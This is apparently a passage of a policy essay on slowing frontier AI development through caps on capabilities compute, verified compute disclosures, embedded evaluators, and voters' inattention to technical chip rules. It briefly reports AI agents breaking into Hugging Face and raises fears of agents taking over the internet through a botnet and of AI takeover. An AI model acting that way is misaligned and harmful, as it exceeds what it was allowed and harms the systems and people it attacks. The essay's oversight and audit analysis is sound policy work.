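Export controls affect which chips Chinese developers can buy, but not how American companies use theirs. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Outside researchers then proposed doing this by limiting capabilities compute, the share of a company's compute used to make its models more capable. That share includes the experiments behind a model as well as its final training run, so a company couldn't escape a cap just by training more efficiently, as it can with the 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds.

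### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Amodei wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could move faster than people's ability to control the results. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

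By "pacing", he means slowing the growth in capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. An extra year or two now, he argues, could greatly reduce the risk, and would also give the public more time to deliberate. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
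2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He also asked governments to support the second step, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. He was probably referring to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

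By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and that it hopes to formalise them, which is a weaker promise than the one about evaluators. He still opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

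"Pacing" is easy to support while it remains this general. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what it meant or how to do it. Leicht expects governments to try it eventually, and warns that they will choose a flawed version unless somebody works out a better one first.

### Where Anthropic's compute goes

A few days after the first essay, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers three measurements outsiders could use to follow that pace: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and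 could be used to control its pace.

From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In its analysis, Anthropic discussed reserving some compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents, but it didn't set a ceiling on its total compute.

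These are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much went to customers. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing puts its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If research took more than half of the compute in July as well, safety work took between 3 and 6 per cent of the company's total compute.

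Anthropic produced the estimate itself, for a single week, using its own definition of safety work. Another company could report 10 per cent by using a broader definition. To compare companies, or hold one to a limit, an outsider would need a common definition and a way to check the figures.

### Dean and Larsen's four steps

On 17 November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a way to provide both. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They call the proposed reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

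First, the company logs everything its chips do. Each entry gives the type of work, the kind of chip and hours used, and who or what started it. A research job also needs a record of its code and datasets. One invented entry in the proposal shows a training script that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. For customer requests, the log gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange feeds into later training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it. When an AI agent launches a job, the log links the job to the agent so that an auditor can trace work that no employee started directly.

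Second, the company converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, adds them up and sorts the work. A thousand hours on a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as 2,000 hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs were capabilities work. The result is a simple fraction:

capabilities share = H100-equivalent hours on capabilities work ÷ all H100-equivalent hours

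The total includes idle time, such as when chips are broken, newly installed or waiting as spares.

Third, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion rates between chips, an estimate of its error, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also picks perhaps 30 projects at random from those it classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be picked, and publishes a short description of each. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The description would still have to be honest, and readers would have to recognise the project as capabilities work.

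Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They suggest that companies first report the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully themselves.

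### Cutting capabilities compute from 66 to 20 per cent

Their example shows how a company might divide its compute before and after it agreed to slow down:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
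| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total capabilities compute (first two rows)** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 1 per cent in the second row is what remains after subtracting the other shares. The first column looks a lot like Anthropic, since the example company uses 6 per cent of its research compute for non-capabilities work.

Under the plan, capabilities compute falls by about 70 per cent, compute for non-capabilities research, which includes safety work, nearly triples, and customers get roughly two and a half times as much compute. A company could accept this more easily than a pause, because it could sell most of the compute it took away from researchers if there were enough demand.

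A limit on the share wouldn't stop capabilities compute from growing, because companies keep adding chips. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20 per cent of the total would match the original 66 per cent after about ten months. The limit would therefore keep the company's capabilities compute about ten months behind where it would otherwise have been.

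In a blog post about the scheme, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period in which AI improves AI, by a year. The same simple calculation gives 13 months, so their estimate is reasonable if compute is what limits research. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to negotiate a more durable arrangement, such as the international agreement that MIRI proposes. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

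AI companies could give safety researchers more compute by taking it from customers rather than from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in an economic model. In the model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

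When Gan assumed a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the chance to 51 per cent. With an assumed chance of 25 per cent, the same shift cut it to 14 per cent. Cutting capabilities research as well lowered the chance by no more than one further percentage point.

That is awkward for Dean and Larsen, whose example gives most of the freed compute to customers. But the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every new capability, which rules out a long slowdown from the start. The model also relies on an assumption about how quickly compute turns into safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. The model is a good reason to ask where the freed compute should go, but weak evidence that slowing down is pointless.

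### What counts as capabilities work

The whole scheme depends on the second step, where the company sorts its work. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They admit they can't give a precise definition.

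Westover and Sheffield (2026) addressed the problem on the same day in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition such that restricting the work it covers would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

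Westover and Sheffield reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, even though that would meet all three conditions. They want companies to be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and they want outsiders to keep access to the models, which spreads power and knowledge about what AI can do. They therefore exempt some activities, including narrowly defined safety work and product development, but would drop either exemption if it proved too hard to judge. They don't much mind how work that uses very little compute is classified.

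Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work in reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan notes, teaches a model both to write code and to be honest. Suppose a company trains a model to admit when its code doesn't work. The model becomes more honest, and users can trust it with longer programming tasks, so a safety researcher and a product manager could both claim the project. Dean and Larsen's rule classifies it as capabilities work because it has some effect on capabilities.

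Westover and Sheffield would also rather limit harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up AI. This makes sense for a limit that companies will be under pressure to evade, but it means the honesty project would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 20 per cent of compute, and a company short of compute might cancel the project. There is a related difficulty in Gan's model, where committing compute to safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

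Chip measurements can't settle such disputes. Workload classification can detect that a chip is training a model, but the honesty project and a project to make the model better at hacking could produce the same readings. An auditor needs to see the code and data and talk to the people who ran the job, which requires far more access than a cloud provider's monitoring does.

### How accurate an audit could be

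Dean and Larsen don't think their basic four steps could verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to evade the limit. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant pressure to evade. That figure assumes companies accept the extra measures, and it is the designers' own estimate, not the result of a trial audit.

The practical effect of the 6 per cent depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company reporting 20 per cent for capabilities could really be using 26. At fourfold annual growth, that would reduce the ten-month delay to about eight months. If it is 6 per cent of the reported figure, the true share would be about 21 per cent and the difference would hardly matter. Under either reading, an auditor could distinguish a company that had slowed down from one still spending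 66 per cent on capabilities. Under the first reading, the auditor couldn't reliably enforce small differences between companies, which rivals might argue about.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that no audit method removes the danger that executives will lie or that staff will hide something from them. Still, a disclosure with a known error would be better than what the public has now. It would also help with other ways of slowing AI development. A company that promised to hold back a model, use a safer but less efficient training method, or respect a limit on pretraining loss would need to show that it wasn't breaking that promise on some of its chips.

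### Who should set the pace

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says the companies shouldn't be deciding this at all. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere, but points out that when Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they interfered with its plans.

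Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. An evaluator whom a company invites in has neither advantage. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the company's employees earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there, but the money to match those salaries would probably come from people with a stake in the company's success. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

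Karpf somewhat overstates how much Amodei relies on self-regulation, because Amodei had already asked governments in his first essay to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other companies. In the second essay, he goes further and proposes legislation on all five elements. He also responds to the suspicion that Anthropic wants a weak federal law to replace stronger state ones. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law.

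This is a good response to the charge that the companies would be accountable only to themselves. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic couldn't drop the rules when they became inconvenient, and courts could still hold it responsible for accidents. Karpf's complaint that the industry is shaping its own regulation still stands, because the head of a leading AI company is proposing what the law should contain. Karpf would prefer existing regulators to act more aggressively, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable.

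Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also objects to Amodei's strategy of staying at the front so that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this makes the strategy a bad trade-off, because rivals copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safety practices.

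An early example of high-access evaluation supports both sides. On 5 November, METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The result was published even though it was unflattering for a company calling for a slowdown. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

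The reason is plausible, since publishing better training methods would undermine any attempt to slow the industry down. METR also had the right to disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could state its main conclusions freely. But readers had to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR isn't independent enough for that trust, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

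Legislation could fix the last of these problems by giving evaluators a right of access that companies can't withdraw. It would also need to provide independent funding and let someone other than the company decide what to redact. A regulator could see the full evidence even when the public couldn't, as bank supervisors do. Compute disclosures would need less secrecy than METR's study, because a company can publish the share of its chips used for capabilities work without revealing what its researchers found.

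## Why voters rarely take up technical AI rules

If AI companies published the share of their compute that goes to capabilities work, most voters would probably never see the figure. Few are likely to know about the 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds that California and New York use to determine which developers must report accidents. Political scientists began explaining this kind of inattention in the 1950s, and their explanations predict different things about what voters know and what might interest them. Three surveys from the spring and summer of 2026 partly test these predictions.

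### The price of an informed vote

The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that it is usually rational to be ignorant about politics. Even free information takes time to absorb. In return, a voter becomes more likely to pick the party that would serve them best, but this makes a difference only if their single vote decides the election. Downs made the argument in words, but it amounts to saying that a voter should study a policy only if

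p × B > c

Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the voter gains if the better party wins, and c is what the voter gives up to find out which party that is.

A New Yorker could read up on the RAISE Act before choosing a governor. Suppose the right governor would cut this voter's own risk of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point, which the voter values at $100,000. If one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, the expected gain is one cent, which doesn't justify spending an evening reading the law and its amendments. Downs stressed that this conclusion holds however much the voter stands to lose, so even people who think AI might kill them have little selfish reason to study AI law.

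The argument is much weaker for unselfish voters. If the right governor were worth $100,000 to each of New York's roughly 20 million residents, the total would be $2 trillion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of securing it would be worth $200,000. Downs avoided this result by assuming that people act mainly in their own interest. Even an unselfish voter, though, has hundreds of other issues to study, and learning about technical AI rules can improve their vote only if the candidates disagree about them.

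People still pick up some political information without trying. Downs called this the "free" stream, and his examples were small talk with friends and the radio on the drive to work. On this account, voters should recognise the companies that come up in everyday life but know almost nothing about compute thresholds. The exceptions would be people who enjoy following policy, expect an extremely close election, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. Hardly anyone has a good reason to read November's export rule except data-centre operators close to the limit of about 758 H100s for Chinese customers.

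Downs thought most citizens would be better off if everyone were well informed, but no individual can bring that about by studying the issues. A government can't force people to be informed either, because it would have to decide what they should know and then test them on it. Telling voters that compute policy is important therefore won't change their incentives much.

### Answers without opinions

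People who have never thought about an issue often answer a pollster's question about it anyway. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

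A simple calculation shows how few settled opinions this implies. Suppose a share s of the public has a fixed view and everyone else answers at random between two sides. Half of the random answers will match by luck, so

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 13/20

which gives s = 0.3. On these assumptions, only about three people in ten had a real opinion.

Gradual changes of opinion don't explain the unstable answers, because answers given four years apart differed no more than answers given two years apart. Converse concluded that on some issues the public consisted of a small group with stable views and a large group who, as Cizmar (2011) puts it in *“Easy Issues” in American Politics*, "essentially flip a coin". The pattern was clearest on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, on which fewer than one in five Americans had a settled view.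 Converse called such unstable answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Philip Converse*.

A pollster could test this on compute rules by asking people whether legal duties should begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, then asking them again two years later. Converse's account suggests that most people would switch answers about half the time, as if choosing at random, while a small group who follow AI policy would give the same answer both times. He called such a group an "issue public" and found that these groups differ from issue to issue.

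Other researchers blamed the questions rather than the public. Cizmar describes a 2008 study by Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, who combined each person's answers to several questions on the same broad topic, such as the government's role in the economy. The combined answers were stable and helped predict how people voted. Similarly, a person might consistently want strict rules for AI companies but have no idea where a threshold should be. That opinion would be real, but too general to help a legislator choose a number.

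The political scientist John Zaller argued that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations are at the top of their minds. If so, the wording of a question can influence the answer by bringing some considerations to mind.

### Hard issues and easy ones

Voters become passionate about some policies without studying them. In *The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, Carmines and Stimson (1980) explained this by distinguishing between hard and easy issues. To vote on a hard issue, a person has to compare what each candidate's policy would do. An easy issue produces a gut response, so a person can vote on it with very little political knowledge. Carmines and Stimson found that people who voted on easy issues were no more sophisticated than people who didn't vote on issues at all.

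In their account, an easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has been on the political agenda for a long time. Applied to four compute policies, those tests give roughly this result:

| Policy | Symbolic or technical | End or means | First prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling AI chips to China | Mostly symbolic | Close to an end | 2022 |
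| Chip Security Act | Some of each | Means | 2025 |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Technical | Means | 2023 |
| Cap on capabilities compute | Technical | Means | 2026 |

None of these policies has been around for long, but the chip ban comes closest to being easy, because voters can have feelings about selling chips to China without knowing what a chip does. The threshold meets none of the criteria, and the cap is harder still, because even the researchers who proposed it can't say exactly which work it would cover.

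An issue can still change from hard to easy. Cizmar gives the example of the American election of 1896, which centered on the extremely technical question of whether the government should coin silver as well as gold. But crop prices had been falling for years, farmers couldn't repay their debts to eastern banks, and they understood that more money in circulation would raise prices. William Jennings Bryan told the Democratic convention that the gold standard would "crucify mankind upon a cross of gold", and the dispute produced one of the few major realignments of American parties.

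The farmers Bryan spoke to already knew they were in debt. No comparable group already feels the effects of a compute threshold, so it is a much less promising subject for a speech. A politician might have more luck with a particular accident. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents outside regulation. A politician could say that the law didn't cover the break-in, which is much easier to understand than an argument about FLOP.

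Cizmar also ran experiments with easy and hard wordings of several issues, including limits on imports and a return to the gold standard. Cizmar concludes in the dissertation that political debate makes issues easy, but that politicians have limited power to reframe them. Cizmar also argues that the economy and foreign policy are better described as "performance" issues than as hard ones. Voters can judge performance issues by how well things seem to be going. They might judge chip controls the same way, by whether China appears to be catching up, without forming a view on licensing.

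### Rules that work out of sight

Voters may see nothing to judge when a compute rule works. Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, called her 1999 article on infrastructure "a call to study boring things", according to *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020). Infrastructure sits inside other structures, its daily users take it for granted, and it usually becomes visible only when it breaks. The idea applies well to compute, although Star was advising researchers on what to study, not explaining elections. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't see the cluster that runs it, let alone a register of clusters or a log of chip activity.

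Star also emphasised that the same object can be infrastructure to one person and an obstacle to another. A staircase helps people who can climb it but blocks someone in a wheelchair. On this view, the first to notice a compute rule would be those it obstructs, such as a cloud company that needs a new licence. Similarly, a data centre is invisible to its distant users, but its neighbours can see and hear it.

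Rules built into hardware would be especially easy to overlook. Star retold a story, which she hinted might not be true, about a town planner who built low bridges to keep buses and their passengers out of parts of a city. A car driver passing under such a bridge would have had no reason to suspect a policy. The proposed limits on connections between groups of chips would be similarly hard to notice, because they would obstruct large training runs but still let AI systems answer ordinary questions.

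Star's account seems only partly right in implying that a failure should bring compute rules to public attention. When a power station fails, the lights go out, but if a developer trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the American thresholds miss it without any visible sign. Even if an accident follows, people may never hear that a threshold existed. *Now You See It* (2021) argues more generally against assuming that breakdowns teach people how infrastructure works. The break-in at Hugging Face revealed what OpenAI's agents could do, but it took a specialist to connect it with a compute threshold in a statute.

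### Which companies voters had heard of

The best evidence on what voters learn in passing comes from *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026). The three California Institute of Technology researchers surveyed 2,187 registered voters between 13 and 20 March 2026, using the polling company YouGov's online panel. They listed ten technology companies and an invented one, Moros, and asked, "Which of the following companies have you heard of?"

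| Company | Share who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google | 96% |
| Apple, Meta, Microsoft | At least 92% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Nvidia | 54% |
| Anthropic | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 42% |
| xAI | 15% |
| Moros (invented) | 1.8% |

Very few people claimed to know the fictional company Moros, so most respondents were probably answering honestly. Three quarters knew OpenAI, and about half knew Nvidia and Anthropic. But companies with more computing power weren't necessarily better known. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, was by far the least familiar of the real companies, though it owns the chips at Colossus 2, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's list. Some people may know its chatbot, Grok, or its founder, Elon Musk, without recognising the company's name.

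These results fit Downs's account quite well. The best-known companies sell products that people use at home or at work, so people learn their names without looking for them. Awareness of the other companies varied between groups. Men were 25.5 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Nvidia, and people with a postgraduate degree were 25 points more likely than those with no education beyond high school. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic.

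People can recognise a company's name while knowing very little about it. Alvarez and colleagues note that they didn't ask how people knew the names, and some may have known Nvidia only as a share price. While 54 per cent had heard of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, the share who understood the rules on exporting those chips was probably much smaller.

### A four-to-one majority from one sentence

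Three months later, a large majority of likely voters supported a bill about those same chips. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. The pollsters named the Chip Security Act and asked whether people supported or opposed it, after a single-sentence description saying that chip exporters would have to carry out extra checks and tell the government about signs that their products were going to "banned countries or users".

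The survey covered two other bills in the same way. The MATCH Act would make companies in allied countries follow American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would strengthen Congress's oversight of chip exports to "countries of concern".

| Bill | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| MATCH Act | 63% | 14% | 23% |
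| AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% | 13% | 21% |

This result seems to contradict the idea that voters have no opinions on technical rules, because random answering can't explain it. If people who answer at random split evenly between support and opposition, half of them would be among the 15 per cent who opposed the Chip Security Act. At most 30 per cent of the sample could therefore have answered at random.

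But people who form an opinion on the spot may still answer alike if the question's wording favors one answer. The one-sentence description says that the countries and users are already banned, and that exporters would report signs of chips going to them. Almost anyone who thinks the government should enforce its own laws will be inclined to agree. The description omits any drawbacks or objections, such as the industry's claim that the requirements might be infeasible or the worry that foreign customers won't buy chips that can track them. It also omits that, under the House committee's version, periodic audits could be enough.

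The three results were similar, which also suggests that people were responding to the general aim. One bill concerns reports from exporters, another the behaviour of allied countries, and the third the balance of power between Congress and the president. A person who had studied them might easily support one and reject another. Yet support varied by only six points and opposition by two. Support differed somewhat more by party, with 77 per cent of Republicans but only 50 per cent of independents backing the MATCH Act, so respondents weren't treating the questions as identical.

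The March survey gives a rough idea of how many answers in this poll rested on very little knowledge. In March, 46 per cent of voters hadn't heard of Nvidia, yet only 24 per cent in this poll were unsure about the Chip Security Act. If the two samples represent similar voters, at least 22 per cent took a side on the bill without having heard of the main company it would regulate. The share could be lower if more people had heard of Nvidia by June, and people can oppose chip smuggling without knowing the company's name. Still, legislators shouldn't treat the 60 per cent as voters' judgment of how the bill works.

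The survey's questions about priorities were even easier to agree with. Asked about advanced AI chips and technology, 64 per cent of respondents preferred "restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security", while 25 per cent preferred helping American companies to sell more. The words "when needed" avoid most of the disagreement, because the political dispute is over when restrictions are needed.

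The AI Policy Institute describes its research and polling as independent, but it announced the results under the headline *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), and its director, Daniel Colson, said voters support "smart export controls". He also said the data suggested that voters "understand" advanced chips primarily as a national security concern. The poll doesn't establish that, because the pollsters described the bills in terms of banned users, China and countries of concern before asking about national security.

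### A stricter chip policy than the president's

A survey for American Compass (2026) gave respondents more to consider. The think tank campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China and promoted that proposal alongside the results. YouGov interviewed 1,039 people from 1 to 5 May 2026 and selected 1,000 of them to match the population of registered voters.

YouGov asked about chip sales in two steps. Respondents first read an argument for selling AI chips to China (American companies would come to lead the Chinese market) and one against (the United States should keep the largest possible lead), then chose a side. Next they read arguments for and against a compromise, selling only chips a year or two behind the best, and could either keep their original position or switch to the compromise.

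In the end, 58 per cent wanted to ban all sales, 33 per cent would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9 per cent would sell the most advanced. This is better evidence of a real preference than the June poll, because people had read the other side's case. The wording wasn't perfectly neutral, since it stated as fact that the United States was "far ahead" of China in AI chips. The published wording also lists no "not sure" option, so some people with no view on chips probably had to pick an answer. On the same survey's question about whether President Trump should seek closer economic ties with China, 22 per cent chose "not sure".

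People's reasons were less settled than their positions. American Compass gave everyone who wanted some restriction three arguments for it: that China steals technology from American companies, that the United States is in a race with China, and that AI is too dangerous to share with an authoritarian government. More than a fifth said none of these was a good argument. They may have had reasons that weren't on the list, or little more than a feeling about China.

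Respondents were also less hostile to China than the 58 per cent suggests. American Compass classed 39 per cent of them as "China hawks", because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even among these hawks, 55 per cent wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China, and only 24 per cent wanted further separation. A person can consistently want more trade in general and none in advanced chips, which is roughly what many supporters of export controls want. Converse, however, might have seen these answers as a sign that people don't connect their opinions into a system.

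Neither pollster asked people how much they cared about chip policy compared with other issues, or whether it would affect their vote. A politician could therefore ignore a 58 per cent majority without losing votes. The polls also don't show whether opinions would last, since neither pollster interviewed the same people twice.

The published results from the three surveys don't cover compute thresholds, cluster registers or limits on capabilities compute, and the surveys didn't test whether people knew the current chip rules. Pollsters could fill this gap by describing an invented bill alongside the real ones, as the Caltech researchers did with Moros. If 60 per cent of voters supported a chip bill that didn't exist, the result for the real bill would look much less impressive. Pollsters could also give half the sample the usual description and the other half the same description with the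 main objection added.

### Following somebody else's lead

Voters may not need to understand compute rules if they can follow somebody who does. Downs pointed out that voters who roughly know each party's ideology can choose between parties without comparing every policy, as long as the parties act consistently with what they say. Voters can also take cues from groups. Cizmar describes a "likability heuristic", in which voters infer where certain groups stand on a policy from how much they like those groups. Some researchers have found that people using such shortcuts often vote as they would have with better information.

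Most people can't judge a drug trial, but they can reasonably trust a doctor. Similarly, if parties, unions or consumer groups took clear positions on AI rules, a voter who trusted one of them could make a sensible choice without knowing what a FLOP is. This is a serious objection to the more pessimistic readings of Downs and Converse.

However, a cue helps only people who know who holds which position. According to Cizmar, Delli Carpini and Keeter reply that many citizens lack even this information. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an analysis published on a libertarian website, argues that shortcuts can't overcome widespread ignorance and sometimes make it worse. Downs identified one way this could happen. People who want to persuade others will supply only the facts that help their own side, which can mislead a voter without making them believe anything false.

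Politicians also have to provide the cue. Carmines and Stimson, in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, studied how racial desegregation came to divide the American parties. Politicians in Congress signaled their positions first, and the public responded later. If AI follows the same sequence, voters will divide over compute rules only after the parties do.

The parties haven't divided clearly on chips. President Biden introduced the controls, and the Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, is one of its sponsors. Cooperation between the parties may produce better law, but it gives voters no simple way to tell which side they are on.

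In the May survey, 67 per cent of Republicans supported a complete ban, compared with 55 per cent of independents and 50 per cent of Democrats. Trump's policy at the time was to allow sales of the H200, a chip a generation behind Nvidia's best, which was close to the compromise that YouGov described. Republicans should have been the most willing to accept such sales if they had taken their cue from him. The question didn't mention Trump, and the survey can't show whether Republicans disagreed with his policy or hadn't heard of it. In either case, hostility to China seems to have influenced them more than loyalty to the president.

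China works well as a cue because it is a familiar group that people already have feelings about. Converse found that opinions were more stable when a policy plainly helped or hurt a visible group, even among people who knew little about politics. He also described how quickly voters in 1960 learned that the Democratic candidate was Catholic, and the message "This stops China getting our chips" is about as simple as that fact.

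Thresholds lack such a cue. A Republican could conclude that the party opposes them, since Trump revoked Biden's order and has ordered challenges to some state AI laws. A Democrat in California would have had more trouble working out the party's position, because Governor Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed one bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and signed another a year later. Voters who know the two bills well enough to understand why he treated them differently no longer need a party cue.

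Companies also provide cues, but these cues are hard to interpret. A voter might reasonably trust Anthropic when it asks for a lower threshold, because that would tighten the rules on Anthropic itself. Karpf would say that Anthropic's proposals mostly serve Anthropic. Also, more than half of registered voters hadn't heard of the company in March. METR and MIRI have less obvious commercial interests, but they weren't on the Caltech list and are probably much less familiar to voters.

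The available cues therefore let voters give politicians a general direction on chip exports, but are much too weak for that on thresholds or limits on capabilities compute. Even on exports, the cues don't help voters judge how the rules should be designed. A voter who wants to keep chips from China has no reason to prefer timed signals to periodic audits, although that choice may determine whether any smugglers are caught under the Chip Security Act. Under the House committee's version, the Commerce Department would make the choice, and chip exporters have a far stronger incentive than voters to tell it what they want.

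## Who decides when the public is not watching

Few voters are listening when chip exporters tell the Commerce Department what they want from a tracking rule. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins in such cases. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Few voters cared about these rules, and managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in office. Managers had much less success with executive pay, which angered voters.

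Culpepper argues that politicians gain few votes by mastering a subject voters don't follow, so they rely on people who already know it. Those people often work for the companies affected. They brief legislators, sit on the working groups that draft rules and explain the subject to journalists. Once voters start paying attention, a politician can win votes by standing up to business, and expertise gives companies less influence.

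### Why companies lobby and voters don't

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why companies organise more easily than the public does. People can enjoy a good law without having helped to pass it, so most leave the work to others. Somebody will act alone only if

F × V > C

V is what the whole group would gain, F is that person's share of the gain, and C is the cost of acting. Lobbying can fail, so a company would multiply the left side by the chance that its campaign changes the outcome.

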